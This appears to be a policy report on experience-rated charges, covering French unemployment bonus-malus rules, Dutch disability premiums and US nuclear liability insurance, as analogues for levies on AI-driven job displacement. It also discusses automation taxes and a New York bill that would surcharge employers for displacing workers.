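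The maximum premium rate limited how much small firms paid for their disability cases. To cover a former worker's benefits of €10,000 a year, a company with a wage bill of €300,000 would need a premium rate 3.3 percentage points higher. In 2013 the minimum and maximum rates for small firms were only 1.09 points apart, so the company would have paid at most €3,270 more a year. Hassink and colleagues estimate that from 2007 to 2011, small firms bore about 20 percent of the cost of a new disability case, while larger firms bore nearly all of it.

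Without such a limit, one employee's illness could threaten a small company. The maximum rate for large firms was heavy, reaching about 9 percent of the wage bill in 2004. Jansen and colleagues list bankruptcy among the risks of experience rating, citing de Groot and Koning (2022), *A burden too big to bear?*. The Dutch government has dealt with this risk by giving small firms a lower maximum or no individual rate, which also removes most of their reason to prevent disability.

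### The French bonus-malus

France has set unemployment contributions employer by employer in some industries since September 2022, under a system it calls the bonus-malus, so Guo and Johnston's statement that only the United States does this is now out of date. According to Dares (2024), the labor ministry's research office, the system aims to reduce the number of short contracts and make them longer. Hiring on fixed-term contracts of less than a month had grown two and a half times in 20 years.

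The scheme covers employers with at least 11 workers in sectors where short contracts are common. Until February 2026 it covered seven such sectors, including food manufacturing, transport, and hotels and restaurants. Unédic's *Réforme 2019-2021* (2025), an evaluation by the body that manages French unemployment insurance, counts just under 30,000 covered firms, or about 15 percent of French firms of that size.

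A firm's separation rate is the number of its contracts that ended during a year divided by its average number of workers. A contract counts if the worker was already registered as a jobseeker or registers within three months. Resignations don't count. If the worker came from a staffing agency, the separation goes on the record of the company that used the worker, so a French company, unlike an American one, can't keep separations off its record by hiring through an agency.

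The formula compares the firm with the median of its sector. The current version is in Unédic's *Circulaire n° 2025-05 du 1er mai 2025* (2025):

contribution rate (%) = 1.46 × (firm's separation rate / median separation rate) + 2.54

The rate can't go below 2.95 percent or above 5.00 percent. A firm exactly at the median pays 4.00 percent, the same as employers outside the scheme. All three rates were 0.05 percentage points higher until May 2025.

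Take a haulage company with 100 workers who earn €30,000 each, so that its payroll is €3 million. Suppose the median in its sector is 50 percent, or one separation a year for every two workers. (The published median for transport and storage was 43 percent in the year to June 2024.)

| Separations in the year | Contribution rate | Yearly contribution | Cost of one more separation |
|---|---|---|---|
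| 10 | 2.95% (minimum) | €88,500 | €0 |
| 30 | 3.42% | €102,480 | €876 |
| 50 | 4.00% | €120,000 | €876 |
| 80 | 4.88% | €146,280 | €876 |
| 200 | 5.00% (maximum) | €150,000 | €0 |

Between the two limits, ending a one-week contract can cost the company more than the week's wages, which are about €577 for a worker on €30,000 a year. At 200 separations, however, another one costs nothing, and the company would have to cut the number to 84 to save any money.

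According to Unédic, firms at the maximum rate account for more than 80 percent of all separations in the scheme. Among firms paying more than the standard rate, 68 percent would pay nothing for one more separation, while 8 percent would pay over €1,000. The scheme therefore gives the strongest incentives to firms that account for relatively few of the short contracts.

### What comparison with a median leaves out

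If a fuel crisis made every haulage company in the example end twice as many contracts, the median would rise from 50 to 100 percent, and a company that went from 50 separations to 100 would still pay 4.00 percent. The formula therefore doesn't raise a company's rate for a shock that no company could control, which answers the old objection that employers shouldn't pay for recessions.

But rates would also have stayed the same if the median had doubled because every company replaced permanent drivers with day labor. The charge for each separation would have fallen from €876 to €438, because the median is in the denominator. A relative charge gives each firm a reason to do better than its competitors, but it doesn't make a sector pay more when all its firms get worse together, unless the government raises the standard rate. If a levy compared AI developers only with each other, a harm that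 all their models caused equally would not raise any developer's rate.

Unédic points out that contribution rates also hardly change if all firms cut separations by the same proportion. Separations in the covered sectors fell by 8 percent between the 2023 and 2024 rating years, yet three quarters of the firms at the maximum or minimum rate stayed there. Unédic estimates the 2024 surcharges at €298 million and the discounts at €285 million, so the scheme mostly moves money between firms in the same sector.

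A firm's contribution rate can change even if its own behavior stays the same, because its sector's median can change. The published median for transport and storage fell from 70 percent to 44 percent between the first and second years. A company with a steady separation rate of 60 percent would have gone from a discounted contribution rate of 3.83 percent to a surcharged one of 4.57 percent, and could not have known the new rate in advance. The drop in the median may partly reflect a change in which firms the scheme covered, since the first year excluded those hit hardest by the pandemic.

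The choice of comparison group matters as much as the formula. One covered sector, a mixed category of "other specialized, scientific and technical activities", had an average separation rate of 295 percent and a median of 9 percent. A few firms with very high turnover had brought the sector into the scheme. Because the median is so low, a firm with 100 workers reaches the maximum rate at 16 separations.

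### Small effects on short contracts

Some firms in the covered sectors are exempt, mainly because of the collective agreement that applies to their workers. Unédic compared 2,916 of them with 16,222 firms subject to the charge. Between 2019 and 2023, the average separation rate fell from 145 to 128 percent at firms subject to the charge and from 132 to 118 percent at exempt firms, so it fell about 3 percentage points more at the firms subject to the charge. Unédic's text gives the two declines as 15 and 11 points, a difference of 4. The analysis leaves out hotels and restaurants. The pandemic also disrupted most of the years before the charge began, so it is hard to tell whether separation rates in the two groups were following the same trend.

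An official evaluation committee reached a similar result. Bjaï, Fauvre and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport du comité d'évaluation de la réforme de l'assurance chômage 2019-2021*, report that in its first period the scheme lowered separation rates by about 2.5 points and made contracts about one day longer on average, with no measurable effect on employment. A fall of 2.5 points is less than 2 percent of the level Unédic recorded in 2019, so the scheme has changed little so far.

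The effects were mostly at the smallest firms and at those paying a surcharge. The result for small firms is a little surprising, because they knew little about the scheme, according to a summary of earlier interviews in the parliamentary record, Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 03 avril 2024* (2024). Some larger firms regarded the surcharge as a fixed cost. A significant minority, which paid a surcharge below the maximum, had given some agency workers permanent jobs or lengthened their assignments. This fits the table above, since those are the firms that can save money by changing.

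A firm's separation count can also fall without its jobs getting better. Unédic gives the example of an agency worker with 20 assignments a year at one company. If that worker stops registering as a jobseeker, the company's count falls by 20. Companies may also have used more apprentices, whose contracts don't count.

### Choosing the event that counts

In March 2026, France changed which job separations count toward its short-contract charge. Employers' federations and unions had agreed the new rules in *Avenant n° 1 du 7 juillet 2025* (2025), and the government made them binding through the Journal officiel's *Arrêté du 18 février 2026* (2026). Only contracts that lasted less than three months now count. Seasonal contracts and dismissals for serious misconduct no longer count. The wood, paper and printing sector left the scheme because its average separation rate of 144 percent was below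 the 150 percent threshold. Unédic's *Paramètres utiles* (2026) lists six covered sectors in July 2026, with the same minimum and maximum rates as before.

The scheme now also compares each firm with a narrower group inside its sector. This is fairer to a firm whose work differs from the rest of the sector, but Unédic had warned that smaller groups make rates more volatile. Smaller groups also weaken the charge on separations that are common throughout a trade. Makers of fresh bread and pastry had a median separation rate of 440 percent, against 191 percent for food manufacturing as a whole, so a typical one paid the maximum rate. If the scheme compared bakers only with other bakers, the typical one would pay the standard rate. The 2026 groups are broader than that, but they move the scheme in that direction.

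The main weakness of the Dutch disability premium is its delay. Going onto disability benefits is a good event to count because it is serious and hard to conceal. But it happens a year or two after the illness begins, and the premium changes two years after that. Koning and Lindeboom, cited by de Groot and Koning, attribute the long fall in Dutch disability cases to the greater role of employers, with a strong emphasis on early intervention. Sick pay gives an employer a reason to act in the first week, so a charge on an earlier, less serious event may do more to prevent the serious one.

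The event counted in France, the end of a job, comes quickly and is easy to record, but it is a poor measure of harm. Until 2026, dismissing someone with 20 years' service counted the same as ending a one-day assignment, and now such a dismissal doesn't count at all. A hotel that replaced its permanent receptionists with software would pay no surcharge. If it replaced its day workers instead, it would have fewer contracts to end the following year, and its contribution rate could fall.

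## Nuclear power insurance, where accidents are too rare to rate

Since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, no accident at an American reactor has cost the public more than the first layer of insurance could pay, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Insurers therefore have almost no losses they can use to tell a safe reactor from a dangerous one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a well-run reactor has one chance in 10,000 of a serious accident each year and a badly run one has one chance in 1,000. Over 20 years, the first has a 99.8 percent chance of no serious accident and the second a 98 percent chance. An insurer that knew only their accident records could hardly tell them apart, and the credibility formula would give those records a weight close to zero.

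Insurers therefore price reactors on inspections and minor faults, and after a very costly accident every operator would have to pay, whoever caused it.

### Who would pay for an accident

The Price-Anderson Act was meant to encourage private investment in nuclear power by limiting what an operator could owe after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, enforces the insurance rules. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each reactor site must have $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. If a court finds that this may not cover the damage, the owners owe up to 5 percent more, about $7.9 million per reactor.

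This adds up to about $16.3 billion, which is also the limit on liability. Beyond that, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

The second layer ignores a reactor's record. The Congressional Research Service (2018) explains that the charge falls equally on every reactor of at least 100 megawatts. Nobody pays it in advance, and no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the maximum would take nearly seven years. At current amounts, the scheme would divide the cost of an accident like this:

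| Damage to the public | Paid by private insurance | Charge per reactor | One reactor's share of the damage | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| $2 billion | $500 million | $15.8 million | 0.8% | $0 |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | 1.0% | $0 |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | 0.3% | $33.7 billion |

A company with one reactor pays the same charge whether the accident happened at its own plant or a thousand miles away.

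The scheme does make it easier for victims to claim. After a severe accident, insurers and operators give up most of their legal defenses, so a victim only has to show that radioactive material from the plant caused the harm. The operator's policy also covers suppliers and contractors that contributed to the accident, so a company that sold the plant a faulty valve would normally pay victims nothing itself.

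The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including living expenses for families who left the area. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. No operator has had to pay the second-layer charge.

### Pricing a reactor without a loss record

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells all the first-layer insurance. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress that consultants prepared for the NRC, describes how the pool sets its premiums. Without a credible history of losses, its underwriters rely mainly on judgment, considering the reactor's type, use, containment, size, location and operating history.

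Size and location usually make the most difference, because a large reactor near a city could do more damage than a small one in the countryside. An operator can't do much about either once it has built the plant, but its operating history depends more on care. That history includes releases of radioactive material, compliance with regulations and abnormal events. The underwriters compare each reactor's performance with all the others they insure, then give it a credit or an extra charge.

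The pool also sends its own engineers to the plants. They collect information for setting premiums and recommend ways to make accidents less likely or less harmful, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*.

Near-misses and minor faults happen often enough to compare plants. Workers' compensation ratings give small injuries so much weight for the same reason. Rating plants this way assumes that one with fewer faults is also less likely to have a catastrophe, which is plausible, but the insurers can't check it against their losses. An operator could fix the pumps that fail every few months and still be unprepared for a once-in-a-century flood.

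The credits are also small compared with the value of keeping a reactor running. An average single-reactor site paid about $1.1 million for liability insurance in 2025. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) puts the wholesale price of electricity at $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour and a nuclear plant's running cost at about $15. Even at $50, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn $35,000 an hour above its running costs, so a 20 percent credit on the premium would be worth about six hours of operation.

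Part of the premium does depend on actual claims, but only on those of the industry as a whole. The insurers put about 75 percent of each premium into a reserve fund, hold it for ten years and then refund whatever share the industry's claims history allows. They returned 92 percent of the reserve premiums paid in 2008, but only 21.5 percent of those paid in 1989.

Under this arrangement, a safe plant gains little from preventing its own claims. In 2019 an average single-reactor site paid about $740,000 into a fund that took in roughly $86 million a year. If refunds fall in proportion to what each site paid in, a site loses less than one cent of refund for each dollar of claims it causes.

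Actuaries faced the same problem when they insured the plants themselves against damage. *Nuclear Property Insurance*, an actuarial paper from the early 1970s, set out a rating plan based on the expectation that half of all losses would come from claims above a normal limit. The plan gave full credibility, or weight, to experience with ordinary losses. It gave none to experience with larger losses until premiums over a 20-year period exceeded $12 million, then 5 percent for premiums up to $40 million, and never more than 50 percent.

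### The operators' own inspectors

After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring operators to insure their own sites so they could afford to make a damaged reactor safe and clean it up. The minimum is now $1.06 billion, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells this coverage. NEIL is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, so the operators bear one another's losses. It also took on 27 percent of the liability pool's exposure in 2019.

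The operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to inspect their plants. INPO's teams assess each plant's staff, equipment, procedures and management, then give the plant a numerical grade. NEIL considers the grade when it sets a reactor's premium, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The operator of a badly run plant can therefore pay more before any accident happens.

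INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst performers. But chief executives worried about the risks of such candid reports, so inspectors toned down their criticism. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. The chief executives still see one another's grades at a closed annual meeting, where INPO's president praises the best plants and works down to the worst, a practice one executive called "management by embarrassment."

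Taylor and Wolak describe how INPO dealt with Philadelphia Electric, whose managers at the Peach Bottom plant would not enforce its standards. Two evaluations a year apart found serious problems. INPO's president wrote a stern letter and met the company's executives, but the next evaluation was still poor. An industry panel then criticized senior management so harshly that the company's board pushed the top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted, and safety and reliability improved.

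INPO could embarrass Philadelphia Electric's managers, but only the NRC had the legal power to close the plant. The possibility of a shutdown may have helped INPO get its way. Insurance costs probably contributed little to INPO's influence. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the involvement of top executives and tough private reviews, and explicitly not to costly penalties.

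### What made the plants safer

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. They produced about 60 percent of their maximum possible output in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent by the late 2000s. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, who found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown also fell and that the decline sped up after the accident. INPO's own index of plant performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004.

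These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from INPO. Output had been rising since the early 1970s, before INPO existed. The risk of unplanned shutdowns fell most at the plants with the worst records, as it would if INPO had put pressure on them, but plants with unusually bad records often improve anyway. Because INPO inspected the whole industry, there were no uninspected American plants to compare with.

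Taylor and Wolak credit INPO with a major role but also list other causes. Companies merged, and the number of firms operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by the time Taylor and Wolak wrote. Some state regulators began to reward owners for producing more power, as did new wholesale markets. All these changes gave owners a reason to avoid breakdowns.

The NRC also changed its oversight after Three Mile Island, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the NRC's effect from INPO's. Commentators have argued that the NRC leaves much of its oversight to INPO and often adopts INPO's standards as its own.

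In 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, the NRC ordered operators to protect additional emergency pumps and generators, install better gauges in spent-fuel pools and, at reactors similar to Fukushima's, improve or install emergency vents. American Nuclear Insurers did not change its premiums because of Fukushima, so American operators made these improvements because of the NRC's order and not the price of liability insurance. Arceneaux and colleagues conclude that the NRC's rules since 2001 have made accidents less likely and less severe, though they were writing for the NRC.

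Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, reports that nuclear insurance premiums are related to measures of safety. Insurers charge less for reactors with better operating histories, so the two would be related even if premiums did not influence operators. On this evidence, INPO's inspections probably made plants safer, but there is little sign that the premiums tied to those inspections did.

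### Whether shared losses make operators careful

After Three Mile Island, Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other nuclear executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." An accident at one company's reactor could turn the public against all of them, and every owner would have to pay the second-layer charge. Each company therefore had a reason to inspect the others and to accept inspection itself.

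Losing the right to operate is by far the larger of these two threats. At Taylor and Wolak's prices, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time earns about $276 million a year above its running costs. The second-layer charge is at most $166 million, spread over several years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling likewise concluded that nuclear power and aviation became safer mainly because neither the public nor the government would have tolerated frequent accidents.

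A shared reputation isn't always enough, as the oil industry shows. The American Petroleum Institute set safety standards for offshore drilling while also lobbying for the companies that had to follow them. An industry representative told the commission that these standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator." INPO avoided this conflict by working only on safety. A threat to close the whole nuclear industry was also easier to believe because power companies can produce electricity without reactors, and this may have helped INPO.

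Critics of Price-Anderson object that the limit on liability weakens operators' incentive to take care. Cohen (1979) analyzed the act in terms of moral hazard, and Horst, in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, treats the limit as an implicit subsidy. If an operator could reduce the damage from a possible accident from $50 billion to $20 billion, its liability would stay the same. It would lose its reactor either way, which is a strong reason to prevent a meltdown but not to spend money on limiting the harm to people nearby.

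Soon after Three Mile Island, Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* proposed repealing the Price-Anderson Act, abolishing the NRC and letting insurers enforce safety standards. Insurers would then have more to lose from a careless operator, but only up to the amount they were willing to cover. The act already requires operators to buy as much liability insurance as private companies will sell, which is now $500 million per site. Without the act, the operator would have to pay for any damage above that, and few companies could pay for a $50 billion accident.

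Some owners may not be able to pay even the current charge. A parent company can own a reactor through a limited liability company, which may protect the parent from the reactor's debts. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examined the insurance rules for such owners. If owners defaulted after an accident, American Nuclear Insurers would advance up to $30 million, less than a fifth of the maximum charge for a single reactor.

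The collective charge also gives an individual operator little reward for being careful. If a new safety system saved $1 million a year in expected second-layer costs, a company with one of the 95 reactors would save about $10,500, and the other owners would save the rest. A company with 20 reactors would save about $210,000, so mergers strengthen the incentive. In a pool of five equal members, each would save $200,000.

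Operators can partly solve this problem by inspecting one another, but then they control the inspectors. The blogger Devanney complains that INPO belongs to the plant owners rather than the insurers, has no competitors and has become obsessed with paperwork. According to Devanney, a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability premium. A monopoly run by large utilities might also hinder new companies.

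Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that frontier AI developers have similar problems, since a disaster caused by one could damage the reputation of the others and cost more than that developer could pay. Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, ideally from a single mutual that covers a few large developers.

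## Which costs of job displacement fall on others

A corrective levy on job displacement must be based on a cost that the company doesn't bear when it decides to automate and that isn't simply someone else's gain. Such a cost is harder to identify in a layoff than in a reactor accident, which harms people who had no dealings with the plant's owner. A laid-off worker loses a wage, but the company saves the same amount, and its customers may pay less.

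### Why a lower wage is not enough

Suppose a translation agency starts using AI and cuts its prices. To compete, freelance translators accept $300 for a job that used to pay $500. They lose $200 on each job, and their clients gain $200. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, because the agency's decision affects other people only through prices or wages. The translators may well deserve help, but their loss alone doesn't show that the agency should have used less AI.

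Even a fall in output doesn't prove that. In a model that Asriyan (2026) describes, automation takes over junior tasks, which lowers pay early in a career and raises it later. Fewer people then choose careers that depend on experience, so experienced workers become scarcer and output can fall. But any policy that prevented this would hurt someone, such as workers who are already senior and get the higher pay without having first had the lower pay.

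### Public benefits and lost taxes

When someone stops working, the government pays more in benefits and collects less tax. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) cites an estimate that each American out of work cost the public $4,900 a year in the early 2010s. The figure was $2,300 for the short-term unemployed and $6,300 for those out of work longer. The paper puts the effective tax rate on labor at 25.5 percent, so a worker who costs an employer $60,000 a year brings in about $15,300 in tax.

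At those rates, the public loses about $8,800 if the worker is unemployed for six months and about $43,200 if the worker is unemployed for two years. An employer can't know in advance how long a worker will be unemployed, so a fixed charge per worker would often be far too high or too low.

The lost tax is also smaller than it looks. *Automation and Taxation (2021)* points out that companies that automate still pay taxes on profits, sales and their remaining workers' wages. Suppose software does the $60,000 job for $18,000 and the company keeps the difference as profit. The company owes an extra $7,350 in tax at 17.5 percent, the average rate American corporations paid in 2018. That replaces about half of the tax the government lost. Once the worker finds another job at similar pay, the government collects more than it did before.

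Benefits are easier to charge to an employer than lost taxes, because the state has records of whom it paid and which employer let them go. The American unemployment tax already recovers part of that money, so a new levy would have to exclude that part to avoid charging for it twice. Lost income tax has no such link to layoffs, because the government loses the same revenue when a company uses software from the start and never creates the job.

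### Workers who cannot borrow while they retrain

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows how a fall in wages can become inefficient. In the model, automation lowers pay in one occupation. Workers get only occasional chances to move to another, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and are permanently less productive after the move. They can't insure against their occupation being automated, and they can borrow very little.

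Suppose a warehouse worker who earned $40,000 lives on $15,000 for a year while retraining and then earns $36,000. The worker would like to borrow against the later wages, but no bank will lend the money. The worker might give up $1.50 of next year's income for an extra $1 now, while the company's shareholders would accept about $1.04 next year in exchange for $1 now. Like a loan, slower automation would give the worker more income during the retraining year and less later. The company ignores this benefit because it values future profits at the market interest rate.

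The argument fails if workers can borrow or have enough savings. It also fails if they can change occupations immediately, because they then have no higher future wage to borrow against.

For the United States, Beraja and Zorzi calculate an optimal tax on automation that starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation would take 22 years to reach its halfway point instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations would gain the equivalent of a 0.80 percent rise in consumption. Other workers would lose the equivalent of 0.19 percent and new generations 0.08 percent, for an overall gain of 0.20 percent. In a draft released in 2022, they estimated the overall gain at about 4 percent, so the result seems to depend heavily on the details of the model.

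This tax has the same rate for every company, whatever its layoff record. In a footnote, however, Beraja and Zorzi suggest that compulsory severance pay, or higher payroll taxes for companies with more past layoffs, could also curb automation. Severance pay reaches the worker during the lean year, whereas a tax helps then only if the government passes the money on. Severance pay and layoff-based taxes would both miss some of the harm in the model, where workers leave because their wages fall, not because anyone dismisses them.

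The argument may also be weaker for AI than for industrial robots. Beraja and Zorzi note that language AI tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily.

### Lost customers

Workers are also customers, so a company that replaces them reduces the sales of other companies. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues for a tax on this effect. In its basic model, several identical companies sell the same product at the same price, and each chooses how many jobs to automate. Wages are fixed, and the companies' owners spend none of their profits on the product.

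Suppose ten companies pay each worker $60,000 a year and AI can do the same work for $18,000. Workers spend half their income on the industry's product, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their pay through new work or benefits. Each automated job saves its employer $42,000 and costs the industry $21,000 in sales. The employer bears only a tenth of that loss, or $2,100, so it automates some jobs that the companies would have kept if they had decided together.

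The tax that corrects this is the part of the loss that falls on competitors:

tax per automated job = share of income spent on the product × share of pay not recovered × wage × (1 − 1 / number of companies)

In the example, it comes to $18,900. Small changes in the assumptions can shrink the tax or turn it into a subsidy:

| Change to the example | Tax per automated job |
|---|---|
| None | $18,900 |
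| Workers spend 5% of their income on the product | $1,890 |
| Displaced workers recover 90% of their pay | $2,700 |
| Displaced workers recover all of their pay | $0 |
| Displaced workers find jobs that pay 10% more | −$2,700 (a subsidy) |
| One company supplies the whole industry | $0 |

Few industries sell half of what their own workers buy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model of one industry understates the problem, because layoffs also reduce spending on everything else. But a model of the whole economy has to count everyone's spending. With the numbers above, the loss disappears if owners spend half of their profits on the product. The $18,000 that each company pays for AI is also income, and the basic model leaves out what its recipients buy.

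A deeper problem is that the lost spending only makes the product cheaper in the basic model, because companies produce as much after automating as before. Sellers lose and the remaining buyers gain, as with the translators and their clients. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure losses in money. When they consider AI that raises output, they concede that this measure understates what people can buy.

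Lost demand is clearly wasteful when it leaves people and machines idle. Fornaro and Wolf model that case in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026). In their model, automation moves income from workers to owners, who spend less of it, and this can cause a slump with high unemployment. A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by keeping the economy at full employment, but it may have to accept higher inflation at first and may later be unable to cut interest rates far enough. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest adding employment subsidies or labor tax cuts.

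In *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, the Bank of Canada economists Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) also find that AI can cause short-run unemployment when wages are slow to fall. A tax per automated job might be useful if central banks and governments failed to respond to this unemployment. Even then, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the effect may be too small to detect as long as displaced workers find new jobs quickly. They suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, since automation would normally raise profits.

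In their model, some popular alternatives wouldn't slow automation. A tax on profits takes the same share of whatever the company earns, so the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it. A universal basic income pays people the same amount whether or not they lose their jobs, so each layoff still removes as much spending as before.

### Harm to local communities

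If a town's largest employer automates, shops lose customers and families may move away. Some of this loss is again a transfer, because a family that moves spends its money somewhere else. But long-term unemployment can harm relatives, friends and neighbors, and Acemoglu and colleagues mention effects on political behavior too. They leave all of this out of their calculations because it is hard to measure, so there is no estimate to base a tax on.

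Any such charge would probably have to vary by place, because a uniform charge per worker would be too high for a large city and too low for a town with one employer. Five hundred layoffs might have little effect in the city on anyone but the workers and their families, but could badly damage the town.

### Taxes that favor machines

Taxing workers more than machines can also lead companies to automate too much. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the effective tax rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. The rate on labor stayed around 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent counting the benefits people lose when they take a job. The 5 percent figure depends on a rule in the 2017 law that let companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately from 2018 to 2022, so it may not describe the current system.

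Suppose a task costs a company $100 if a worker does it, including about $25 in tax, and $98 if software does it, including almost no tax. The company saves $2 by switching, and the government loses about $25. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation" because it replaces a worker without making the economy much more productive.

They calculate how different taxes would change employment and welfare, starting from the rates of the 2010s:

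| Policy | Tax on labor | Tax on capital | Automation tax | Employment | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates of the 2010s | 25.5% | 10.0% | None | No change | No change |
| Best general rates | 18.2% | 26.7% | None | +4.0% | +0.38% |
| Automation tax alone | 25.5% | 10.0% | 10.2% | +1.1% | +0.09% |
| Automation tax and slightly lower labor tax | 24.9% | 10.0% | 13.1% | +2.0% | +0.18% |

An automation tax is useful only if the government can't correct the general tax rates. With the best general rates, companies already compare workers and machines at prices that reflect their real costs. The automation tax would stop a company from automating a task unless doing so cut the task's cost by more than about 10 percent.

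A levy based on each firm's record would be a poor substitute for either policy, because the tax gap also affects companies that have never laid anyone off. A new company that uses software instead of hiring ten people has no layoffs on its record, so it would pay no levy even though it benefited from the lower tax on software.

The estimates depend on how much less people would save and invest if taxes on capital rose. In a comment published with the study, the economist Eric Zwick cites research suggesting a response about ten times as strong as the one Acemoglu and colleagues assume. A stronger response would justify a lower tax on capital. Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that flaws in the labor market keep employment too low but that capital markets have no similar flaws. When they drop that difference, the gains from better tax rates fall by about half.

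The economist Raghuram Rajan favors a simpler correction in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026). Because American companies pay social security contributions for workers but not for AI, he would tax tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure use. The rate would start low and rise gradually. The tax is also broad, since every company would pay the same rate per token whether it used AI to replace its staff or to help them.

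### The case against taxing displacement

Automation can create jobs as well as remove them. Rajan notes that a company with lower costs can cut its prices, sell more and hire people to meet the demand, and that AI may let someone start a business without paying a programmer and an accountant. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that Acemoglu and colleagues overlook the other useful work supermarket cashiers can do once self-checkout machines take over the till.

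Lawrence Katz, who also commented on the study, cites French research in which automation increased employment in industries that faced foreign competition. A French factory that automates and keeps its customers may save more jobs than it cuts. Katz doubts that tax officials could tell harmful from useful automation, and expects companies to relabel equipment to avoid the tax. Linking a company's tax to its employment would be simpler, but so many other things affect employment that Katz fears unintended distortions.

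Like the American unemployment tax, a charge on layoffs would not reward employers for the public benefit of hiring and could lead them to hire less. If the public loses about $20,000 a year when a $60,000 job ends and the worker stays unemployed, it gains about as much when another company hires that person for a similar job. A government could pay an equal credit for each hire, but the result would be close to a general employment subsidy. Katz prefers such subsidies, aimed at the workers most at risk, over an automation tax.

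Another advantage of general insurance is that nobody has to prove why a job disappeared. A worker whose employer closes because a competitor uses AI needs as much help as one whose own employer automates. Insurance that replaces lost wages also directly reduces the borrowing problem and the loss of demand. But it is expensive. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that matching the benefit of their automation tax would require wage supplements worth about $20,000 for the average worker in an automated occupation.

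### What a charge per worker could cover

The case for a charge per displaced worker is strongest for unemployment benefits, because their cost rises with each layoff and the state records it. But the benefits cost the same whether the employer replaced the worker with AI or lost a customer, which is a reason to charge employers more fully for all layoffs rather than single out AI.

The borrowing problem could justify compulsory severance pay or a charge that funds payments to displaced workers, mainly those with few savings. If the harm to communities could be measured, it might justify an additional charge in places that depend on one employer.

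Lost income tax, the tax advantage of machines and weak demand depend on how many people work and what they earn and spend. It makes little difference which company laid workers off. Governments can deal with these costs better through general tax rates, employment subsidies and monetary policy or, if those fail, through an automation tax at a single rate.

In most of these arguments, the company that ignores the cost is the employer deploying the AI, not the developer. But Acemoglu and colleagues make one argument that applies to developers, who choose whether to build tools that replace workers or tools that give them new tasks. If low taxes on machines have already pushed research too far towards replacement, correcting the tax rates may not be enough to redirect it. They suggest subsidizing technology that creates new tasks and temporarily discouraging automation research. Under such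 a policy, a developer's costs would depend on what it chose to build, not on how many people its customers laid off.

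## Bills that would charge companies for jobs lost to AI

Legislators in New York and Mississippi have proposed charging employers that replace workers with AI. Members of Congress have mostly proposed taxing the companies that build AI or run its data centers, based on their sales, computing or size. None of these proposals has become law, and none would base a developer's rate on how many people lost their jobs to its products.

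### The 250th job in New York

The proposal closest to experience rating is S1854-A, the New York State Senate's *New York workforce stabilization act* (2025). Under this bill, a corporation would owe a surcharge once it had dismissed a certain number of employees, or substantially cut their hours, because of automation. The surcharge is 2 percent of its business income base, which is roughly the taxable profit that the state attributes to New York. The threshold depends on the employer's size:

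| Employees | Displaced employees that trigger the surcharge |
|---|---|
| 100 to 250 | 25 |
| 251 to 500 | 50 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 100 |
| More than 1,000 | 250 |

Suppose a bank with 5,000 employees has a business income base of $500 million. It would owe nothing if it displaced 249 people, and $10 million if it displaced 250 or 251.

If software does a $60,000 job for $18,000, as in the previous section's example, the bank saves $42,000 a year on each job it cuts. Counting only the first year's savings, the bank would save more by cutting 249 jobs than by cutting any number from 250 to 487. If it cut 488 or more, it would save more than it would with 249, even after paying the surcharge. The bill would therefore discourage medium-sized cuts much more than very large ones.

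The surcharge also varies with profit. A bank with a base of $20 million would pay $400,000 for displacing the same 250 people, and one with no taxable profit would pay nothing.

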